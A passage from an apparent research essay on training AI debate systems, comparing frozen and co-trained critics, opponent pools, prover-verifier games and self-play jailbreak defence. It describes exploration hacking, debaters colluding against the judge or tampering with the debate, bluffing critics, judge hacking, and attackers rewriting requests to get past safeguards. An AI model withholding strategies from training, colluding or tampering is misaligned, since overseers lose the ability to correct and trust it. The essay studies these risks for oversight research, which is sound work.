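If the critic is frozen, the proposer keeps moving in one direction for as long as training lasts. When the proposer and critic take turns training for 25 steps each, each overcorrects for how far the other has moved, and that distance roughly quadruples every round.

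The game proves that two players can fail to settle even when a balance point exists and each of them always moves in the right direction. A developer can't use it to decide how long the turns should be for a language model, because the incentives in debate are different. In $J=xy$, neither player has any reason to prefer zero except the other's behaviour. In a debate, right answers earn more than wrong ones whenever $d$ exceeds $f$, the rate at which the judge rejects right answers, so the proposer has an incentive to be accurate that doesn't depend on reacting to the critic.

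Even a weak pull can reverse the spiral. Suppose both players move at once, but each also moves toward zero at a tenth of the strength with which it responds to its opponent:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta(y-0.1x),\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta(x+0.1y).$$

After 100 steps with $\eta=0.1$, the distance has shrunk to 0.61 times its starting value instead of growing to 1.64 times. Many training algorithms include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can steady the players in a similar way. But the penalty pulls them toward the starting model, which may not play honestly.

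### When critics forget how to refute

Debate could also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues feared that honest agents might forget how to expose lies, in which case one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

The critic forgets how to find errors because an improving policy gives it fewer to practise on. If 98% of the policy's answers are right, a batch of 500 debates contains only ten with a real error. In the other 490, the critic can earn reward only by making a correct answer look wrong. The Google DeepMind runs on mathematics showed no clear cycling, but roughly a quarter of the answers were still wrong at peak accuracy, so those runs don't show what happens when the critic has almost no errors left to find.

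Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training. The critic would keep seeing answers from earlier proposers, including their lies, and the proposer would keep facing earlier critics. They warn that a pool may not work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo used one, but later versions did not.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached top human level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a player that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat an earlier version. DeepMind kept frozen copies of past players in a league and matched the main players most often with the opponents most likely to beat them. The league also contained "exploiters", which were trained to find weaknesses in other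 players rather than to be strong all round.

Game theory gives some support for this. Suppose each player in the toy game can choose only $+1$ or $-1$. If each always picks the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle through the four combinations forever. If each picks the best reply to the average of all the other's past moves, both averages approach zero, which is the balance point. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. However, her result applies only to the averages. Each player's latest move is still $+1$ or $-1$, and a developer deploys the latest policy, not the average of every policy so far.

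In debate, training the critic against a pool of old answers takes little compute, because the answers are saved as text. The developer can show the critic a saved answer, collect several critiques and train only on those critiques. This also works when the critic and proposer share weights, since the critic's updates come from the critiques, whoever wrote the answer. Training the proposer against a pool of old critics takes more compute, because a saved critique of one answer can't be reused for another, so an old critic has to run again on each new answer.

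### Retraining in rounds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built a pool into a training schedule at OpenAI. They trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score the solutions. The verifier does the work of a debate judge more than that of a critic, but it has the same trouble keeping up. Each round goes as follows:

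1. The researchers train a verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Half the solutions are right and half are wrong, according to reference answers.
2. They freeze the verifier and train a prover against it under two prompts. The "helpful" prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that do.
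3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the data carries over. In the toy game, long turns were dangerous because each player could move far before the other responded. Here, resetting the weights and stopping early limit how far the prover can move in one round.

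The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier over successive rounds. But it shared weights with the helpful prover, which might have held it back, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack the finished verifiers, using three kinds of reward. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps on any verifier after the first. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth verifier. Retraining on old opponents made the verifier harder to exploit, including by attackers it had not trained against.

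The benefit depended on the verifier's size and the prover's reward. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, although they can't rule out poor tuning. In another variant, the prover got a fixed penalty whenever its solution did not match its role, however convincing the solution was. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed then fell between the second and fourth rounds before rising again. The researchers think the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution right. Training against a pool of past opponents doesn't help much if the verifier can recognise them all by style.

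Kirchner and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem. A mathematical proof may have no short answer to check against a reference, and as the policy improves, its errors become harder for people to find. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using its verifier, a model that checks proofs, to help label the verifier's own new training data. The policy writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier lists the flaws in each proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong.

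The verifier first learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the verifier's. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while making up the flaws. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

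Shao and colleagues train the verifier and the proof generator in long, alternating phases. In each iteration, they train the verifier, copy its weights to start the generator, and train the generator with the verifier's score as its main reward. They then combine both skills in one model, which becomes the starting point for the next verifier. This arrangement is halfway between a separate critic and self-play, because the generator and verifier have separate weights while the generator trains, but each inherits what the other has learned.

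New proofs are labelled through repeated checking. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and a second model votes on whether each reported flaw is real. If the vote confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If it confirms no flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are sent to human experts or dropped from the data. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two iterations, and the researchers say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

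Running a verifier several times on the same proof raises the chance of finding a flaw. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding it, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance. The next verifier can then learn to find it on the first try. But if the chance is 1%, 16 analyses find the flaw only 15% of the time, and if the verifier never finds that kind of flaw, the procedure labels the proof as perfect. Retraining on such labels would make the blind spot worse. Occasional human checks on proofs that pass every analysis would be the natural safeguard.

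The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Human experts graded the proofs. These are strong results for a policy that trained against a model's verdicts. Shao and colleagues compared the system with other companies' models but not with a version whose verifier stayed frozen, so we can't tell how much the retraining contributed.

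A critic that cooperates with the policy may need far less retraining. In *ACC-Debate*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions and another to give it feedback. They trained the critic while the answering model stayed fixed, then trained the answering model to use the critic's feedback well. They planned to repeat this, but one pass was enough in practice. Both models are trained to reach a correct final answer, so an improvement in either raises the same score, and neither is rewarded for undoing the other's progress. In debate, every gain for the critic is a loss for the proposer, so no single score has to rise throughout training.

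### Fixed and moving opponents

The closest published comparison between fixed and co-trained opponents is *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). They trained one model to play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards. The defender should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and a separate model judges the result. Some requests only look harmful, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

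Liu and colleagues give an argument for letting both the attacker and the defender learn. If the defender can always score zero by refusing, then at equilibrium its average score can't be below zero. If any request could push the score below zero, the attacker would switch to that request. At equilibrium, the defender's response to every request must therefore be safe by the judge's standard. This argument fails if either side is frozen, because the attacker must be able to switch requests and the defender must be able to adapt.

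The researchers compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against a model with 14 billion parameters, on four tests of disguised harmful requests. For the last two columns, they mixed in ordinary training on good responses to preserve the model's ability to converse.

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, mixed | Self-play, mixed |
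|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Self-play did clearly better in the plain version and better by a smaller margin in the mixed one, where it made no difference on the DAN test. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became nearly perfect against those attacks, but not against new ones. The self-play model refused slightly more harmless requests on one test, complying with 95.5% of them compared with 98.3%.

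An attacker trained against a frozen defender found one weakness and kept exploiting it. A single tactic, often some version of a "disinformation campaign", made up 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to block whatever worked. The attacker trained against the frozen defender also drifted away from the requests it was supposed to rewrite, which made its high success rate misleading.

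This is good evidence that a fixed opponent can teach a model narrow habits, but weaker evidence about a frozen critic, because the fixed attacks were a dataset and could not respond to anything. A frozen critic still reads each new answer and writes a new critique. Self-play also trained on about 50% more samples and took 44–48% longer in the plain version. And the moving opponent shared the defender's weights, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of co-training from that of shared weights. Testing a separate attacker that learned alongside the defender would have made it possible to separate them.

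### Is a frozen critic enough?

Evidence is mixed on whether a debate critic needs to be trained alongside the policy. Kenton and colleagues call co-training essential, and their preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than RLAIF. In a 2026 post on debate with best-of-N optimisation, the group Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic helped and that making it stronger added no measurable benefit.

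Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among samples, without training any model. For each question, its researchers drew 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about \$500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every exchange. To imitate a better-trained critic, the researchers picked the critique, typically out of ten, that most lowered the judge's assessment of the solution. To imitate a better-trained proposer, they picked the solution that held up best against critique, then checked whether it was correct.

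The main set contained 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions and the proofs, accuracy fell when the solution the judge rated highest was picked from a larger pool, a clear sign of judge hacking. Adding one ordinary critique reduced the problem. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of question. The pattern was similar on 30 randomly chosen questions.

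The averages combine results that varied by question. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions because it was more likely to find an input that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and choosing harsher critiques made the result worse.

In one of the post's success stories, the critique that convinced the judge reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The question asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample case. A weak critique tried the smallest tree with two branches, calculated 6 steps and noted that the formula also gives 6. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tried the same tree, calculated 4 steps and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's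 estimate fell to zero. The formula is wrong for this tree, but the correct number is 5, because the walker reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge rewards the wrong calculation along with the right verdict.

A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique had little effect except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues scored each answer with a single critique, so drawing several per answer might help training more than a stronger critic would. This would work whether the critic is frozen or still being trained.

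Arcadia Alignment rightly calls its result inconclusive. The experiment used few questions, and the estimates get noisier as the critic is optimised harder, because they then depend on a few extreme critiques. The larger problem is that the policy never changed. The proposer's solutions all came from the same model, so the critic had no new habits to keep up with. Best-of-N also picks a winner separately for each question, so it can't reproduce a trick that a policy learns on one problem and then uses on thousands of others. The result suggests that a prompted critic is good enough against a policy under light optimisation pressure, but the experiment didn't test whether the same critic would still be good enough after a long training run.

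The Google DeepMind runs are more relevant because their frozen critics did face a policy that kept changing. But without published figures, the runs are weak evidence for co-training, and the critics, which were different models from the policy, may have been poor from the start.

Both findings could be true, since a frozen critic might help for a while and then fall behind. If so, a run with a frozen critic should look like successful debate training at first and get worse later, and refitting the critic to the latest answers should restore performance. If instead the critic was bad at convincing the judge, the run would look no better than ordinary RLAIF from the start. A developer could test this by training three policies against copies of the same separate critic, one frozen, one retrained at intervals and one co-trained, and measuring $d$ and $f$ on fresh answers throughout. Nobody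 seems to have published this comparison for debate.

### What a safety argument would need

It may be enough for a developer who wants better answers that accuracy stops falling, but one who wants to rely on debate for safety has to show more. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The first two of its four main claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, and that at such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.

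"Global" means that neither player could gain much from any other strategy, including ones it never tried during training. Neither a stable win rate nor a match against slightly older and newer opponents establishes this. Buhl and colleagues expect models to generally approach equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play. The toy game shows that this doesn't happen under every training schedule, so a developer would need evidence about the actual run.

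The main worry in the safety case is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a strong counterargument that it would rather people didn't learn about. Training would then settle at a point that looks like equilibrium but isn't. The safety case therefore needs "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. According to the safety case, nobody knows how to get these yet.

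One suggestion is to hold the proposer fixed and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the proposer was already playing well. In the toy game with moves between $-1$ and $1$, a proposer at $x=0.3$ would fail this test, because the critic can move to $y=-1$ and bring the product $xy$ down to $-0.3$. A proposer at $x=0$ would pass, because the product is then $0$ for every $y$.

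The test needs a critic with its own weights, even if the policy learned by self-play, because otherwise training the critic would change the proposer too. The proposer's reward might fall because the critic found real flaws or because it found a new way to fool the judge. The reward might also not fall despite a serious weakness in the proposer, if the critic holds back.

The third claim in the safety case is that the error rate stays low after deployment, and this depends on continued training. Suppose that no single decision can cost more than $\rho$, that the system makes $k$ decisions before each retraining takes effect, and that there are $T$ decisions in total. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of the order of

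$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

Doubling the delay $k$ doubles this bound, so frequent retraining matters most where a single mistake does serious harm. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to work in which a few mistakes do little harm, such as experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company regularly resets. Even there, the bound depends on the reward continuing to identify bad answers as the policy changes, and a critic that has fallen behind can't ensure that.

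## Will a model attack its own answers in earnest?

A model that criticises its own answers might be too lenient. It might miss a flaw because whatever misled it as the proposer misleads it again as the critic. Or it might object to right and wrong answers alike, which doesn't help the judge tell them apart. Giving the critic its own weights mainly helps with missed flaws, and only if the critic makes different mistakes from the proposer. Leniency and attacks on right answers depend mostly on how training rewards the critic. A separate critic with the usual debate reward has just as much incentive to attack right answers.

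### Leniency and shared goals

In self-play, the critic has no incentive to go easy on an answer that the same weights wrote, because training credits each role only with its own result. A gentle critique of a wrong answer therefore scores badly.

The two roles might still take turns going easy on each other over many debates. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that use information from past debates and argued that this doesn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. In the constant-sum version, each debate has one unit of reward to divide, so 100 debates have 100 units however the players behave. If the critic gives up half a unit today, it can only get it back if the proposer gives up half a unit later, and the proposer does better by keeping it. Unlike debate, games such as the prisoner's dilemma can reward cooperation, because two prisoners who both stay silent serve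 less time in total.

A trained model may not care about reward in the way this argument assumes. Training could give it a goal that stays the same whichever role the prompt assigns. For example, a model that cared about the total reward of both roles would be indifferent between a sharp critique and an empty one, because the total is the same. Any small consideration could then decide which it writes. Kenton and colleagues' penalty for overlong critiques lowers the total, so such a model would prefer a brief concession to a thorough critique that might exceed the length limit.

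The model could also have a goal outside the debate, such as getting a certain kind of answer accepted. The two roles might then collude against the judge to achieve that goal instead of competing for the verdict. They might not need to exchange messages to do this, since two copies of one network can reach the same decision for the same reasons.

Earlier training may have made the model lenient by habit. Debate training can correct this as long as the model sometimes writes a harsh critique, because harsh critiques of wrong answers earn more reward. In the Google DeepMind runs, the critic's early concessions became rare, and the proposer learned to ignore a prompt to give wrong answers. Correction is slow, though, if harsh critiques are rare. If the model writes one in every 1,000 attempts and training samples eight critiques of each answer, fewer than 1% of those groups contain a harsh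 critique. A model that held back on purpose could keep the rate even lower. Buhl and colleagues worry about this behavior, which is called exploration hacking.

A separate critic offers only partial protection. If it starts as a copy of the policy, it has the same goals and habits, and training may not remove them. A critic from another developer inherits nothing from the policy's training, but similar data may have given it similar tendencies. For now, the worry about shared goals rests on argument rather than evidence. In the published self-play runs, critics caused more trouble by being too aggressive than by being too lenient.

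### Why not reward both sides for honesty?

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a powerful model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, so that neither has to beat the other. They rejected this because nobody can define honesty in advance in terms a training algorithm could measure. The reward would have to depend on whether the agents seemed honest, and two agents can seem honest by telling consistent lies.

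A small constructed example shows how the incentive changes. The proposer gives a wrong answer that the judge would believe, and the critic knows the flaw and can explain it. The table shows the proposer's reward followed by the critic's:

| Reward rule | Critic says nothing | Critic exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One side wins | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Both earn 1 if both seem honest | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

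The critic gains by speaking up under the first rule, but under the second, both players lose their reward if it does. This would be true whether the players were one model in two roles or two models from rival companies, so a separate critic doesn't make the second rule safe.

A debate game may not stay zero-sum. Irving and colleagues noted that a very capable agent could tamper with the debate system so that both sides always win. The other agent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but the researchers were uneasy about relying on this. Debate may not be safe if its safety depends on agents never trying to tamper with it.

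They also suggested a variant that removes a different bad incentive. In an ordinary debate, a player that makes an early mistake has to keep defending it, because admitting it would lose the debate. The variant treats the speakers at each step as two new agents, one for each side, and the judge decides which made the more useful statement. The seventh agent on one side then has no reason to defend a lie or an honest mistake by the second. If the second agent said that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the true figure is 14, the seventh can correct it and be scored on the correction.

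These agents could all share weights, because each is rewarded separately and so has no reason to defend another's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also train one turn at a time, but they reward a rebuttal when it successfully defends the proposer's original answer, so the proposer still has a reason to defend its earlier mistakes.

The variant makes the judge's job harder, because a statement in the middle of a debate may be much harder to score than the whole debate, just as a single move in Go is harder to judge than the result. It is also harder to analyze, because nobody knows an efficient method for solving games with more than two players in general, whereas a computer can efficiently solve a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs are all listed. Irving and colleagues thought the variant might be more powerful than ordinary debate if researchers could overcome these difficulties. It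 can reproduce any two-player debate by giving all the agents on one side the same score, and they knew of no natural way to do the reverse.

### Flaws that both roles miss

A critic with a strong incentive to find a flaw may still be unable to detect it. If a model treats a false theorem as true, it may use the theorem in its answer and then approve that step when acting as the critic.

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are wrong. An independent critic misses 20% of the wrong answers, while a critic with the policy's own blind spots misses 60% of them. Assume for simplicity that the judge rejects every answer in which the critic finds a flaw and that neither critic objects to right answers.

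| Critic | Wrong answers missed | Share of all answers that are wrong and slip through | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Same blind spots | 60% | 18% | 20.5% |

The critic that shares the policy's blind spots lets through three times as many errors. Asking it again can catch only flaws it missed by chance, not those hidden by a false belief it shares with the policy. Training could then make those errors more common, because the policy earns full reward for them.

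An outside critic can be useful here even if it is less capable than the policy. In this example, one that misses half of all wrong answers through lack of skill would let through 15%, fewer than the 18% that the critic with shared blind spots misses. But independence can only make up for some lack of skill, and an outside critic that missed 70% of the wrong answers would be the worse choice.

The 60% figure is invented, and the true one depends on the kind of error. A model that drops a minus sign in one attempt can easily notice it in another, because the slip was partly chance. A misconception is more likely to affect the model both as proposer and as critic. Elasky and colleagues, who used the same model in both roles, found signs of such shared errors. Their critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers, and less often by inventing objections. On the visual puzzles, the critics' errors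 mostly came from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem. These critics had no debate reward for objecting, so the results don't show whether they failed to see flaws or were too ready to agree.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Research on models as judges gives some idea of how common shared blind spots are. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models are biased toward their own outputs when they act as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to fix this.

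They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reflect how accurate the models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. An existing measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Take two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions. With independent errors, both would be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so $c_{\text{exp}}=0.58$. If each model was wrong on 60% of the questions the other got wrong, both would be wrong on 18% of all questions and both right on 58%. Then $c_{\text{obs}}=0.76$ and $k$ is about 0.43. A $k$ of 0 would mean the errors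 overlap only by chance.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, not only their top choices. They then gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They measured how similar the models were from the multiple-choice results. Nine judge models, which did not see the reference answers, decided whether each free-text answer was correct.

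All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Some of this arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was between 0.35 and 0.65. This is good evidence that switching to another model doesn't by itself remove a judge's bias toward models similar to it.

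The most likely explanation is that the judges shared the errors of the models they judged. They relied on their own knowledge, so a judge would have taken a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake itself. This could happen without the judges favoring models for being similar to them. A critic might do better, because its task is to look for flaws and debate training rewards it for finding them. But the same gaps in knowledge would limit what it can find.

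Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This limits what a critic from another developer can add. In the constructed example, if the outside critic missed 40% of errors instead of 20% because its mistakes had become more like the policy's, undetected wrong answers would double from 6% to 12%. The models in the judging experiment date from 2024, so the exact correlations may not hold for newer ones.

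Differences between models are still useful. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. A developer could therefore choose a critic by testing it and the policy on questions with known answers and measuring how much their errors overlap. This overlap is a better guide than which company made the model, and a developer can measure it from the models' outputs without access to their weights.

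To measure how much an outside critic adds in debate, researchers could keep the proposer and judge the same and compare a critic from their own family of models with one from another. Each of the five pairings in Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 paper uses models from a single family, such as a larger Qwen model debating before a smaller one. A reader pointed out that models from one family might understand each other's arguments better but might also share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues replied that they thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect and that they would test pairs from different families within days. Each of the eight cases in their June 2026 update still used a single family, so their work doesn't yet directly show how much an outside critic adds.

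### Critics that must object

Under the usual debate reward, a critic facing a correct answer can raise its reward only by making the answer look wrong. This is true whether the critic is the same model that gave the answer or a separately trained one. A separate critic that can reliably identify correct answers could use that ability to choose the most misleading objection.

The rule for turning the judge's votes into a reward can make bluffing more or less attractive. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected final score but raises the chance of winning, and only winning counts. The debater may similarly look for an unlikely but valid argument, which would be useful, or try a lie.

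Suppose ten judges vote on a critic's objection to a right answer. An honest minor objection always wins three votes. A bluff wins six votes a third of the time and one vote otherwise, or about 2.7 on average. If the critic is rewarded only for winning a majority, the honest objection never earns a reward and the bluff earns one a third of the time. If the reward is the critic's share of the votes, the honest objection earns 0.30 and the bluff averages about 0.27. Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores for this reason. Kenton and colleagues used a graded reward, but their critics still bluffed when the judge was weak. A graded reward discourages bluffs that only occasionally win a majority, but it still favors a bluff that wins more votes on average than an honest objection.

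Irving and colleagues also suggested telling the judge to penalise misleading statements that the other player exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. This makes bluffing riskier, as long as the proposer can reply and the judge can tell a justified complaint from another bluff.

### Critics that may agree

The alternative is to let the critic agree with the answer. Elasky and colleagues did this, and on the three pairings where debate helped, the critic mainly led judges to reject more wrong answers ($d$ rose). With the two Claude Opus models, where the judge had been too strict, the largest change was that the judge accepted more right answers ($f$ fell). On programming problems, they also tried giving the judge two independent defences of an answer, which did not work as well as debate. A model can apparently contribute something by criticising its own answers that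 it doesn't contribute by defending them again.

These critics weren't trained for the role, so they don't show how to reward agreement. To keep a trained critic from objecting every time, a developer could give it a fixed reward for conceding. Suppose that reward is 0.3, objections to right answers win 15% of the votes, and objections to wrong answers win 60%. The critic then does best by conceding the right answers and objecting to the wrong ones, and the developer needs no reference answers for this.

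The difficulty is deciding what the proposer earns when the critic concedes:

| Proposer's reward after a concession | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Margin for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concessions allowed | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.7, so that rewards still add up to 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last row has the largest margin, but a concession gives the two players a combined 1.3, compared with 1 for a contested debate. That surplus could make trading favours worthwhile. Keeping the total at 1 avoids this but reduces the margin. That version might still be worth using if it stopped the critic from getting steadily better at discrediting right answers. Kenton and colleagues tried a related idea in their runs with draws, which did no better than ordinary RLAIF.

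Elasky and colleagues have sketched another reward, in which the players compete only when they disagree. When they agree, they earn nothing, and they lose reward if their shared answer is wrong. The penalty would discourage them from agreeing on a wrong answer for convenience, but applying it requires someone to know that the answer is wrong.

### A critic rewarded for accuracy

Prover-estimator debate replaces the critic with an estimator, which is not rewarded for objecting. In the version that *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested with reinforcement learning, the estimator loses reward only for being inaccurate, so it loses reward when it casts doubt on a true claim.

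Both players, a prover and an estimator, started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but had separate weights. The task was the reading test used in the early self-play experiments. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and broke this claim into smaller ones. The estimator gave each smaller claim a probability, and the prover chose which claim to break down next. At the end, a stronger model checked the remaining claim several times, and the majority vote decided the result.

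If the estimator gives a claim probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, its penalty is

$$(y-p)^2.$$

The penalty for a probability of 0.9 is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The penalty for a probability of 0.5 is always 0.25, so an estimator that can't distinguish true claims from false ones can avoid large penalties by staying near 0.5.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned from the checked claims in every round, while the prover received a reinforcement learning update every fifth round, about 20 in all. The prover earned more reward for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

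Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters were similarly noisy. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it could read the passage.

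Having separate weights did not stop this estimator from rating true and false claims as about equally doubtful, though that isn't quite the same as attacking right answers. A judge that relied on it would reject right and wrong answers at similar rates, so honest answers would have almost no advantage.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable through ordinary training. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They describe the failure as structural, yet they also list small models, short debates and noisy labels among the likely causes. They write in the abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed in the reported runs. They planned comparisons with a single model and with ordinary debate but report no results for either. The experiment also contained no deliberately hidden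 flaws, which are the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The results show that small models failed to learn the game in this setup, but not what better players would do.

Guan and Hou suggest first making the labels more reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and then training both players together. This resembles the order that worked for *Critique-RL*, where the critic learned to classify answers before it learned to give advice.

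### Rewarding both for a better answer

A developer can also reward the critic for helping instead of opposing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Johns Hopkins University did this in *The Alignment Waltz*. They wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests but answer those that only sound harmful, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?"

One model, the conversation agent, writes a reply. A second, the feedback agent, reasons privately about the reply, labels it as unsafe, needlessly refusing, or fine, and writes advice if it finds a problem. The conversation agent then revises its reply. Both agents start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but have separate weights.

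A further language model acts as the judge and labels each reply. The conversation agent earns 1 if its reply is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the improvement that follows its advice:

$$R_{\text{improvement}}=R_{\text{revised reply}}-R_{\text{first reply}}.$$

The feedback agent earns 1 for advice that turns a bad reply into a good one and −1 for advice that ruins a good reply, but only if its own label for the first reply matches the judge's. The researchers found that without this condition, the agent's labels became less accurate during training.

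Late in training, most first replies were already good, so the feedback agent had few mistakes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. It first learned to label replies and give advice while the conversation agent stayed frozen, and then both agents learned together.

The table shows averages over three tests of disguised harmful requests and two tests of harmless ones. Lower is better in both columns. The safety filter is a separate model that substitutes a refusal for any reply it classifies as unsafe.

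| System | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Conversation agent trained alone, with the filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both agents, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Both agents, trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The trained pair did best on both averages. Training only the feedback agent gave 5.1% unsafe replies and 14.2% needless refusals, so training the conversation agent helped too. Rewarding the feedback agent for how good the revised reply was, rather than how much it had improved, raised unsafe replies to 8.4% but lowered needless refusals slightly, to 6.7%.

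The content of the advice also mattered. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the feedback agent with stock sentences based on the correct labels, such as an instruction to avoid unsafe content, and the rates were 7.0% for unsafe replies and 16.6% for needless refusals. The conversation agent seems to have needed a reason to answer requests that looked risky. The trained feedback agent's advice helped even though its own labels were right only 70.1% of the time on one test of harmful requests and 60.6% on one test of harmless ones.

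This reward removes the incentive to attack good replies. The feedback agent offered advice on 6.7% of ordinary requests after training, down from 42.6% before. A lenient feedback agent would gain nothing either, since it earns the main reward only by improving a reply.

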